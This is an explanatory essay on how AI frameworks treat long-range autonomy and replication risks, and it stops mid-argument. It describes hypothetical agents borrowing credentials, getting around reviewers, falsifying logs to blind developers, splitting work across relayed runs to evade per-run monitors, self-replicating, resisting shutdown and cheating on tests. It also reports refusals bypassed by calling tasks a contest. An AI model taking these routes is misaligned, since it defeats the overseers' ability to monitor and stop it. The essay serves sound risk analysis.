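# Long-range autonomy as an AI risk: acting and adapting without human oversight

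## What is long-range autonomy, and what is a research category?

Long-range autonomy is the ability of an AI system to carry out a long sequence of actions, adjusting to obstacles as they come up, without a human directing it. A model that can work alone for days on a useful project can presumably do the same on a harmful one, either because somebody set it to the task or because its training went wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, classes long-range autonomy as a Research Category. This means that OpenAI thinks the ability could lead to severe harm but has set no level of it at which a release must wait, because it does not consider its account of the danger mature enough. The current classification dates from version 2 of the framework, of April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical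 capabilities* (2026), OpenAI committed to revising the framework.

### An agent left alone for a weekend

A language model by itself only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop. The model writes an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. Suppose a developer starts such an agent on a Friday evening, tells it to get the billing program's failing tests to pass by Monday, and goes home. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, edits a file and runs the tests again. Around midnight it traces the fault to an outdated library. It installs a newer version, which breaks something else, and it starts fixing that.

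The software around the model is called the scaffold. It runs the model's commands, stores notes on earlier steps and gives the model another turn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the kind of safety document that a developer publishes with a model, describes a product with a remote web browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to outside applications such as Google Drive. Without the terminal, the same model can do little more than give advice about repairs. An agent's abilities therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model, and scaffolds keep improving. For this reason, OpenAI aims to test its models with the best scaffolds available and still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

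A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one run. By Monday morning the agent may have taken thousands of steps, and each may look harmless even though the trajectory does not. Suppose that on Saturday the agent encounters a locked database, finds a colleague's password in an old settings file, and logs in with it. Agents routinely read settings files and log in to databases, so only someone who looked at both steps together would notice that nobody had given the agent that password. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI added monitoring of whole trajectories after limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had not caught.

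Oversight means that people, or systems acting for them, can see what an agent does and can correct or stop it. The developer could have set the scaffold to ask for approval before each command, but would then have spent the weekend approving commands. A second model could have watched the first and raised an alarm when it used the borrowed password. The developer could also have just read the log on Monday, but that is weak oversight because it would be too late to stop the agent. OpenAI lists versions of all three among its possible safeguards.

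OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy depends on whether people direct an agent, and an agent can work without direction while people still oversee it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which this happened. OpenAI gave Astra, the most capable model it had broadly released, the source code of a widely used web browser, ordinary debugging tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. Security experts monitored the test for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so OpenAI asked for an attack that worked against the public release, and Astra produced one in another 12 hours. That request was the only direction Astra received after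 the initial goal, and people oversaw the work throughout.

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. An agent may be able to use a colleague's password but consistently stop and ask instead. One success establishes a capability, but a propensity is a rate, so measuring it takes many runs in conditions close to real use. The two can move in opposite directions from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which models faced very hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried this in 56% of runs with its production safeguards off. Astra was a much better hacker but never tried it. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy purely as a capability, so a model could have it in full and never misuse it.

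### How the framework sorts risks

OpenAI built the framework around severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Wiping a billing database over a weekend falls far below that threshold.

The abilities that OpenAI watches most closely are its Tracked Categories. It measures them at each covered release (every new frontier model, for instance) and prepares safeguards for the day a model crosses a threshold. There are three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability has to meet five criteria to join them:

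1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm in the area.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model, meaning a stated causal path from the capability to a harm, that ends in severe harm as defined above.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator using the tools of, say, 2021.
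5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

"Plausible" and "severe" overlap a good deal, since both require an account of how an ability could cause a very bad outcome. "Measurable" concerns the state of testing rather than the size of the danger, so an ability could be as dangerous as any on the list and still be left off because there is no good test for it.

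Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal, or if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model at High. For a model at Critical, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's top leadership decides. In April 2025,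 OpenAI had no model at Critical in any category. It gave its first Critical designation to Astra, for cybersecurity, in September 2026.

OpenAI's Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity both mention work that a model completes without human intervention, and OpenAI tested long, undirected work of this kind in hacking with the 29-hour browser test. But no threshold covers a model's general ability to do such work, whatever the field.

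### What Research Category status commits the company to

OpenAI can make an ability a Research Category if measuring it rigorously first requires more research and threat modelling, or if the ability causes no direct harm but could, as it grows, undermine the safeguards against other risks. For each category, OpenAI commits to developing the threat models further, advancing the science of measurement, investing in rigorous evaluations, and sharing summaries of its findings with the public "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether they justify changing practice.

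These are commitments to do research. OpenAI does not commit to testing every new model for a Research Category, or to holding back a release because of any score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary, mentions the new list under the heading "noncentral stuff", which fairly describes its place in the rules, however serious the risks are.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to execute "a long-horizon sequence of actions sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This includes successful social engineering (tricking people into handing over access or information) when the plan needs it. The definition is more demanding than the everyday idea of long-range autonomy because it depends on the kind of harm an agent could carry out, not on how long it can work. An agent that repaired billing software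 for a month would not qualify on that basis alone. Other developers use different criteria.

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to maintain and scale its own operations, and commit illegal activities that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether the model does this on instruction or on its own initiative, but only if it does so without using capabilities in the Tracked Categories. A model that spread by breaking into servers would be using a tracked cybersecurity capability, so ARA seems limited to quieter means, such as renting servers with the proceeds of fraud.

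The other three Research Categories are sandbagging (performing differently in a test than in real use, so that the test result is misleading), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capability.

OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each research category. For ARA, the response is promotion to a Tracked Category. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI would require a misalignment safeguards report for models that also have High or Critical capability in a tracked area. This report is a written case that the model will not cause severe harm by its own actions, with no malicious user involved. One argument OpenAI allows in the report is that the model cannot act autonomously, and it names an evaluation of long-range autonomy as the evidence. OpenAI therefore already has a use for a measurement it classes as immature. The matter is most pressing in cybersecurity, where OpenAI warns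 that a model that combined long-range autonomy with the skill to get past sandboxes and monitors could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

### How "model autonomy" became three categories

The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) had a single tracked category for replication, adaptation and AI research, called "model autonomy", with four levels. At Low, a model could take discrete actions when told to. At Medium, it could chain actions together and acquire resources, for instance by starting a cloud server or completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr, or it could do well-specified coding tasks on a toy codebase. High covered only machine learning, specifically open-ended, novel work on a production codebase that would be a significant step towards the model improving itself. A model reached Critical if it could do any one of three quite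 different things: survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" on minimal instruction, copy itself out past prevailing security, or conduct AI research with full autonomy.

The levels have a fairly obvious gap. A model that could run a month-long fraud but was poor at machine learning would have met no criterion for High in this category, so it would have stayed at Medium until it could survive on its own or escape.

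In version 2, OpenAI split the category, making self-improvement a Tracked Category and long-range autonomy and ARA Research Categories. OpenAI argued that self-improvement could cause a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities, a distinct danger that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and that it calls for different evaluations from the other two. OpenAI considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and ARA "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracking brings, but said both could qualify later.

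The split also removed limits on release and development. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated High for autonomy after safeguards, and could not further develop one that was still rated Critical. Version 2 has no such limits for long-range autonomy or ARA alone.

### Which criteria the two autonomy categories seem to miss

OpenAI does not go through its five criteria for either category, so we can only infer from its wording which ones are unmet. The most clearly unmet is "measurable." OpenAI describes Research Categories as areas that may need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, attributes "mature evaluations" only to the Tracked Categories.

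Long-range autonomy and ARA each only partly meet the "plausible" criterion, for different reasons. The definition of long-range autonomy refers to a High threat model such as a cyberattack, so its path to severe harm comes almost entirely from the Tracked Categories. ARA's definition includes severe harm but excludes the tracked capabilities. Somebody therefore has to show how a model could do damage on that scale without advanced hacking, biological weapons or self-improvement, and OpenAI does not explain how.

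Both abilities seem to be net new, since no software in 2021 could do either. It is harder to tell whether they meet the last criterion, irremediable harm. OpenAI describes self-improvement as potentially irremediable and doesn't address the other two, but this omission is weak evidence that they fail the criterion. A model that copies itself and resists shutdown is a natural candidate for irremediable harm, and OpenAI's 2023 rationale for its Critical level was that such a model would be very difficult to control.

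As of September 2026, OpenAI's published assessments still did not measure long-range autonomy separately. In the Astra system card, OpenAI cites the model's "ability to act autonomously", together with its cyber capabilities, as the reason the framework required safeguards even for internal use, but the card's capabilities assessment has a part for each of the three Tracked Categories and none for long-range autonomy.

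## What counts as acting and adapting without oversight?

Measuring long-range autonomy on its own requires first deciding what counts as having it. Four properties are easily confused: how long the sequence of actions is, whether a human directs it, whether the agent adapts when something goes wrong, and whether the actions would be enough to carry out a severe threat. A system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, nobody worries about a script that renames two million files, even though it performs a very long sequence of actions without human direction.

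The description of long-range autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions a long-horizon sequence of actions, the absence of human direction and a "High" threat model, but not adaptation. The word appears only in the name of the neighbouring category, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), where the Preparedness Framework doesn't explain what adapting consists of. Still, the ability to adapt is implied, because no large operation goes entirely to plan and, without adapting, a model's actions would rarely be sufficient to realize the threat model.

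### How long is long?

OpenAI gives no number of steps or hours, which is probably wise, because a simple count would mislead. The relevant length is the number of steps that must all go right for the last one to work. A script that renames files can fail on file 400 and still rename file 401, but an agent breaking into a network may spend the rest of the week attacking the wrong machine if it misreads the network's layout on Monday.

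Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose a task has *n* steps that all have to work, and each works with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is then *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, an agent finishes 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its own failures, unrepaired failures drop from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises to about 37%. These figures only illustrate the point, because real steps aren't independent (an agent that is confused at step 40 is probably still confused at step 41). Still, they suggest that an agent that can't recover from failures will hardly ever finish a very long task, even if it is good at each step.

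How long a model acts alone may also matter less than the category's name implies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new AI laws, gives examples of a dangerous cyber model. They include one that can run "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive" campaigns. A model that wrecked a power company's network in forty minutes without help would arguably not have shown *long-range* autonomy, but the damage would be no less serious.

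### Direction is a matter of degree

Giving an agent its goal doesn't count as directing it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for instance, covers a model that attacks hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A person who dictates every command is clearly directing the agent. Most real cases lie somewhere between these, and OpenAI's own wording varies within that range. Part of the Critical threshold requires that a model work "without human intervention", but when OpenAI explained in September 2026 why Astra had met it, the company wrote "without a person guiding each step". The two phrases aren't equivalent, because someone who speaks up at every tenth step to warn the agent that a server is a decoy is intervening but not guiding each step.

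It seems more useful to ask what the person contributes. In the 29-hour browser test, the request to attack the public release changed Astra's target but didn't help it attack the new one. If one of the experts had told Astra which component to look at, the result would have been evidence about Astra and the expert as a team. On this reading, an agent acts without direction to the extent that people don't supply the information or decisions it needs to succeed.

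OpenAI's remark about social engineering fits this reading. An agent that talks a help-desk worker into resetting a password depends on a human for a crucial step, but the worker isn't directing the agent. People can take part in an operation as dupes, suppliers or hired workers without directing it.

### Undirected is not the same as unobserved

Direction is about who makes the decisions, and observation is about who can see them. The phrase "without oversight" blurs the two.

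Astra's public release is monitored, but once given a goal, it can work without further human input until classifiers (small models that sort activity into allowed and suspect) stop it. They check its reasoning and actions for activity that looks unauthorised. After a stop in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. When other software calls the model directly, the task ends there.

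For its internal training and testing, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep running for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

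People can also steer an agent without watching it, which is probably easier to slip into than watching without steering. For example, a manager might send an agent new priorities every morning after reading the agent's own summary of the previous day, but never open the log. The manager directs the work daily but wouldn't know if the agent had left something out. By OpenAI's definition the agent isn't working autonomously, yet this might well be the more dangerous arrangement.

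Sometimes nobody oversees a model's actions. Until August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which its models used tools, and concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest.

Whether an agent is unobserved depends on how somebody has set it up, not on its capabilities, and a developer can change that overnight by switching on a monitor. The corresponding capability is getting past the monitor, or doing harm that the monitor won't recognise. OpenAI puts this capability in a separate Research Category, Undermining Safeguards. Anthropic gives it a more central place. The company's argument about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) opens with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

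It also matters *whose* oversight is missing. A criminal who uses an agent to extort money from hospitals may watch every step and correct half of them, so the agent is closely supervised, but by someone who intends the harm. OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate routes to harm, and autonomy plays a different part in each. It saves the criminal labour, so that one person can run a hundred campaigns at once. With a misaligned model, autonomy may mean that nobody is in a position to stop it.

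### What adaptation involves

Suppose somebody tells an agent to keep a website running on rented servers. The payment fails, and the agent tries another card. Even less capable agents can often replan after a failure like this. A month later, the hosting company retires that type of server and changes its ordering system. A plan that worked for weeks now fails, even though the agent made no mistake, and the agent has to notice the change and find out what replaced the old servers and ordering system.

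Then the hosting company's fraud team decides the account looks suspicious, closes it, and starts searching for others like it. This is a much harder problem because the fraud team responds to what the agent does and can learn from every workaround. An agent that could cope with the refused card and the new ordering system could still lose to a competent fraud team within a day.

OpenAI's two definitions do not mention countermeasures, although a model that resists shutdown would presumably face some. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more explicit. Its highest tier for cyber risk includes "adaptation to hardened security defenses", and its highest tier for loss of control includes a model that can gain resources "against active countermeasures". These standards differ because a hardened defence, unlike an active countermeasure, may not respond to what the agent does.

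Some obstacles are meant to stop the agent. OpenAI tested how models respond to such obstacles by starting them partway through office tasks, just after an automatic reviewer had rejected one of their actions. A model could give up, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a badly configured setting to get around the reviewer altogether. OpenAI counted the last two as failures, and Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer.

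Exploiting the bad setting was a rather impressive adaptation, since the agent met an obstacle and found a way past it. It counts as a failure only because somebody had put the obstacle there for a reason. A test that rewards persistence without distinguishing a broken library from a refused permission will therefore reward the behaviour that overseers most want to prevent. Astra's clean record is good evidence about its propensity but hardly any evidence about its capability, since a model that can break out of a hardened browser could presumably have exploited a bad setting if it had been inclined to.

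### Sufficient for what?

The actions must be enough to realise a "High" threat model. OpenAI's one example is a cyberattack, and a good second example is hard to find. In biology, a model reaches High by giving a novice meaningful help with making a known weapon, so the threat model assumes a human attacker. In AI self-improvement, a model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineering assistant. That threshold describes a level of productivity, which an agent can't "realise" as an attack through any sequence of actions. In practice, long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it comes close to meaning the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack alone.

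Long-range autonomy adds something to the cybersecurity category, though not much. OpenAI allows a model to reach High in cybersecurity by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model that can run whole operations would seem to have long-range autonomy already, but one that only finds and exploits flaws may not, because an attack also involves choosing a target, staying hidden, moving through the network and deciding what to do there.

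The same gap exists at the Critical level. OpenAI's published case that Astra is Critical rests mainly on Astra finding unknown flaws and building working attacks from them, and much less on it planning and running a campaign against an organisation. So the designation doesn't establish whether Astra has long-range autonomy, though it makes finding out much more urgent.

### Four hard cases

An agent that spends a week on a coding job after a single instruction works for a long time without direction and adapts constantly. That alone doesn't meet OpenAI's definition, but the definition is about what a model *could* do, and the same model might be able to spend the week on an attack. The coding job is evidence of that ability, but how strong the evidence is depends on how far the skills carry over, which is unknown. A software project doesn't test the agent against people trying to stop it,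 such as a fraud team.

An agent might survey a company's network, break in, and copy its files, with a person clicking "approve" before each stage. Replacing the person with a program that always clicks "approve" is one way to test whether they are directing the attack. If the attack goes just as well, the approvals contributed nothing, and the model has the capability even though a person was involved in this run. If the attack fails because the person had been rejecting bad plans and picking better targets, the person was directing it.

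The same experiment suggests that requiring a person's approval is no safeguard if that person never refuses. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since one of its suggested tests of human oversight is whether users with relevant expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs.

A long task can be split among many agents that each run for twenty minutes, write down what they have learned, and shut down, with the next agent reading the note and continuing. It makes sense to assess the whole series together, even though no single run is long. OpenAI's definition refers to the ability of "a model", which could be read as excluding this arrangement, but the framework's rules on testing apply to agentic systems as well as to models. People also stop work every evening and continue from their notes in the morning.

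The relay does weaken safeguards. OpenAI lists limits on persistence (what an agent can carry over from one moment to the next) as one way to stop a misaligned model, but a shared folder of notes undoes much of their effect. The relay also hides the full trajectory from any monitor that examines one run at a time. For Astra, OpenAI reports that it improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations, though it describes this as protection against misuse by people.

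If a model copies itself only when told to, the instruction doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI's definition of ARA includes acting on explicit instruction. But copying alone is far from enough, since the definition requires all of its parts and copying is only one. Anyone with access to a model's files can copy them with one command, so a model that can type the same command adds very little. It would be more worrying if the copies could pay for their own servers.

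### What falls between the two categories

OpenAI doesn't explain why ARA leaves out harm that relies on tracked capabilities, but the reason is probably to avoid counting the same danger twice, since the tracked thresholds already come with their own safeguards. This leaves ARA to cover whether a model could do severe harm just by persisting, copying itself and stealing.

But real operations mix different methods. Imagine an agent that sends fake invoices, uses the proceeds to rent servers for more copies of itself, and occasionally breaks into a badly protected mailbox to make the invoices more convincing. Breaking into the mailbox is a cyber capability, so on a literal reading this isn't ARA. The agent also need not be High in cybersecurity, because badly protected mailboxes are not "reasonably hardened" targets. And if it isn't carrying out a High threat model, it doesn't have long-range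 autonomy either. Invoice fraud may well be unable to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI probably didn't intend the literal reading. Still, the more ordinary an agent's methods are, the less likely any category is to cover them.

The framework's categories also don't cover a single agent that does great damage by manipulating people, without copying itself or hacking anything. ARA doesn't apply because the agent doesn't replicate, and in version 2 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage policies and monitoring. ARA also doesn't cover an agent that copies itself for years and resists every attempt to remove it but never does anything very harmful, because the definition requires severe harm. Many people would still find such an agent alarming.

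### Where others draw the line

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework closes some of these gaps, mainly by setting a much lower bar for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A fraud that cost a few billion dollars would meet that bar but fall far short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI wrote the newer document for two sets of rules: SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. As OpenAI restates the risks, "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The governance framework's definition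 is therefore about people losing control of a model, whereas the Preparedness Framework is about what a model could do alone. These are different because a model could work alone for a month and still be easy to shut down.

OpenAI then sorts models into three tiers for loss of control:

- At Tier 1, a model reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks, but not at the level of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow situations where somebody has prompted it heavily.
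- At Tier 2, its impact is broadly that of an expert on complex, sustained work, and it can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can operate autonomously for extended periods, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

These tiers are the closest thing OpenAI has to a scale of general autonomy. They also tie autonomy to deception, and OpenAI doesn't explain where it would put a model that was far ahead on one and behind on the other. For example, a model that worked very well on its own but was very bad at hiding things would fit none of the tiers. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement, so their exact wording doesn't deserve much weight. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) called the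 Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic's original policy treated autonomous replication and adaptation as a trigger for stronger safeguards, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. In October 2024 it replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint", which would lead only to further evaluation and faster preparation. It had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first had in mind, did not call for the next set of safeguards. This is a reasonable argument against the levels Anthropic chose in 2023, but not much of an argument against setting a higher threshold.

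Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in early December, has neither the trigger nor the checkpoint. Autonomy is instead one part of a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic is mainly concerned with models used inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

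For OpenAI, the week-long coding job is evidence of whether the agent was capable of mounting an attack. Under Anthropic's policy, the same agent might count towards the threshold because of where it was working, if the code belonged to the next model's training system. A moderate level of autonomy would be enough. It also doesn't matter whether anybody directed the agent, because Anthropic includes both sabotage that people deliberately direct and sabotage that arises inadvertently. Anthropic's policy seems to give the better account of misalignment inside a laboratory, but it is less help with a criminal's agent, which needs no access to anything at Anthropic.

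Anthropic has one rule that depends fairly directly on autonomy, though it requires only reporting. The company's regular public risk reports must cover any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The rule depends on how Anthropic is using the model, which is far easier to establish than what the model can do.

Google DeepMind also treats autonomy as one component of risk. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) connect misalignment to the levels for machine learning research in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They argue that a model at those levels has a potential for "undirected action" and is likely to be built into AI development. An earlier version of the framework took an exploratory approach, based on levels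 meant to warn when a model starts to reason deceptively. DeepMind reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a relevant level, and it has extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for advanced machine learning research.

In April 2026 DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains to notice less extreme risks sooner. They have little in common with OpenAI's Tracked Categories, which are subject areas. A lower level of this kind would suit autonomy well, since the ability seems to grow gradually, but Flynn and colleagues don't announce one for autonomy itself.

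| Framework | What it sets levels or limits on | Part played by autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | A separate Research Category with no threshold; also part of some Critical thresholds |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, written for SB 53 and the EU code | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control; manipulation still exploratory | Loss-of-control tiers combine it with deception; exploratory outside self-improvement |
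| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, automated research | An ingredient of high-stakes misalignment; risk reports must cover internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research |
| Flynn and colleagues, on DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Critical levels that include machine learning research and manipulation | "Undirected action" as a risk at the machine learning research levels |

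None of the three companies has a binding threshold for general autonomy by itself, though OpenAI's exploratory tiers come closest. A company could instead require a safety argument whatever the model's level of autonomy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Such a rule would apply without any measurement of autonomy, although the documentation would still have to address autonomy.

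Anthropic and DeepMind have largely chosen the alternative, which is to set the threshold on something autonomy might lead to, such as automated AI research. That is also difficult to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

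On November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic had released its newest model the day before and judged in the system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

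## How could it lead to severe harm?

These thresholds all assume some account of how an autonomous model would do damage, and three are common. An agent could replace the skilled people in a harmful operation, which would let a small group run many more such operations. It could evade the tests and monitors that developers use to learn about every other risk. Or copies of it could pay for their own servers and multiply until nobody could shut them all down.

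In each case, the model might be following someone's instructions or acting on its own initiative, and the evidence needed to establish the risk differs. If a criminal gives the instructions, it is enough to show that the model could carry them out and that the safeguards wouldn't stop it. If the model acts on its own initiative, it is also necessary to show why it would do so. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) asks AI companies for separate arguments about rogue insiders and about models that misbehave autonomously, with evidence on means, motive and opportunity.

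### Replacing the skilled people

The simplest account requires no bad motive in the model, because a person supplies it. It has five premises:

1. A shortage of skilled people limits how many harmful operations take place.
2. An agent can do the skilled work from start to finish, including recovering when something goes wrong.
3. Attackers can get hold of such an agent and afford to run it.
4. Defenders do not speed up by as much.
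5. The additional attacks add up to severe harm.

OpenAI reasons similarly about cybersecurity. Its High threshold covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The danger is mostly more attacks of familiar kinds, which might upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

Suppose an extortion campaign takes 100 hours of skilled work (an invented figure). If an agent does 90 of those hours, a gang can run ten campaigns with the labour that one used to take. If the agent does 99, the gang can run a hundred. If it does all 100, skilled labour no longer limits the gang. Most of the increase comes from automating the last few hours, which are probably spent working out what to do when something has broken. A model that writes excellent attack code but needs human help twice a day is therefore much less dangerous than you would expect from its code alone.

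A gang could probably afford the computing power. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran capable hacking agents on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1–2 an hour, and a larger model on two newer chips for $5–8 an hour. Safeguards are a more serious obstacle. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious accounts and reserve the riskiest abilities for trusted customers. These measures largely fail once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. Air and colleagues point out that anyone can then remove the safety training by training the model further. Further training may not even be necessary. Their test models often refused to break into a server, but the researchers could get around the refusals by calling the task a hacking contest or a safety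 evaluation.

Defenders can automate too. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. How much this helps probably depends on how quickly victims install fixes as well as on the models, since a bank may take hours and a small hospital may take months.

The step from many attacks to severe harm is the least convincing. If the average campaign costs its victims $1 million (also an invented figure), it would take 200,000 campaigns to do $200 billion of damage, and police, insurers and potential victims would presumably react long before then. Attacks on power grids or hospitals could reach the threshold far sooner, but they require a more skilled model as well as one that can run for a long time without stopping.

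### Blinding the developer

OpenAI warns that such a model could cause the company to lose its ability to track all other risks. It doesn't explain how this would happen, but the steps are fairly easy to infer.

A developer relies on tests to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, and on logs to find out whether it has used a stolen password. The tests, logs and monitors all run on computers, and a model in training may be running its own code nearby. Suppose it has the hacking skill to exploit a flaw in its sandbox and gain the ability to edit the logs. It could delete the record of its escape, but that alone wouldn't achieve much, because engineers change passwords, rebuild servers and compare results, and any inconsistency could give the model away. It would need long-range autonomy to keep the staff misinformed, because it would have to go on falsifying records for weeks and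 adjust to changes that nobody had told it about.

False log entries cause severe harm only if they hide some other danger. For example, the company might release a model, mistakenly believing that it is bad at biology. This path is hard to score because its severity depends entirely on which danger is hidden from the developer.

A rogue employee could order a model to do this, as could a spy with an employee's login. A model might also take the first steps unprompted because of how it was trained. *Landmark new METR report*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that makes a podcast about AI risk, argues that developers reward models for solving problems by any available means, or at least for convincing the grader that they have. Extra computing power helps with that. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. This explains why a model might take computing power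 without permission and hide it, but it doesn't yet explain why the model would deceive the company for weeks about unrelated risks.

The best evidence on how far models could get comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them would keep working by themselves on something that no person knew about or had approved. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. The public account may be slightly favorable to the companies,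 because they could have withdrawn silently before approving any disclosure, and because METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was both hard to defend solidly and of little relevance to its main assessment.

An agent inside an AI company doesn't have to find computing power, because it is already surrounded by it. The main objection to this path is that the developer could detect the agent. The developer owns the machines and can inspect them and switch them off, which is much harder with servers scattered around the world.

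By August 2026, OpenAI had reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had also had a security incident in July, and it rebuilt its research environment so that one compromised task or supporting service would not by itself give a model unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed potentially vulnerable services that many tasks shared.

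Barriers protect less when they share a weakness. In a hypothetical example, three barriers each stop nine out of ten break-in attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. If they all depend on the same flawed server, one in ten could get through.

### A population that pays its own way

METR gave the best-known account of the remaining path in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Air and colleagues credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the end state as a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives its original task and keeps running without anyone's authorisation. The argument needs all of these premises:

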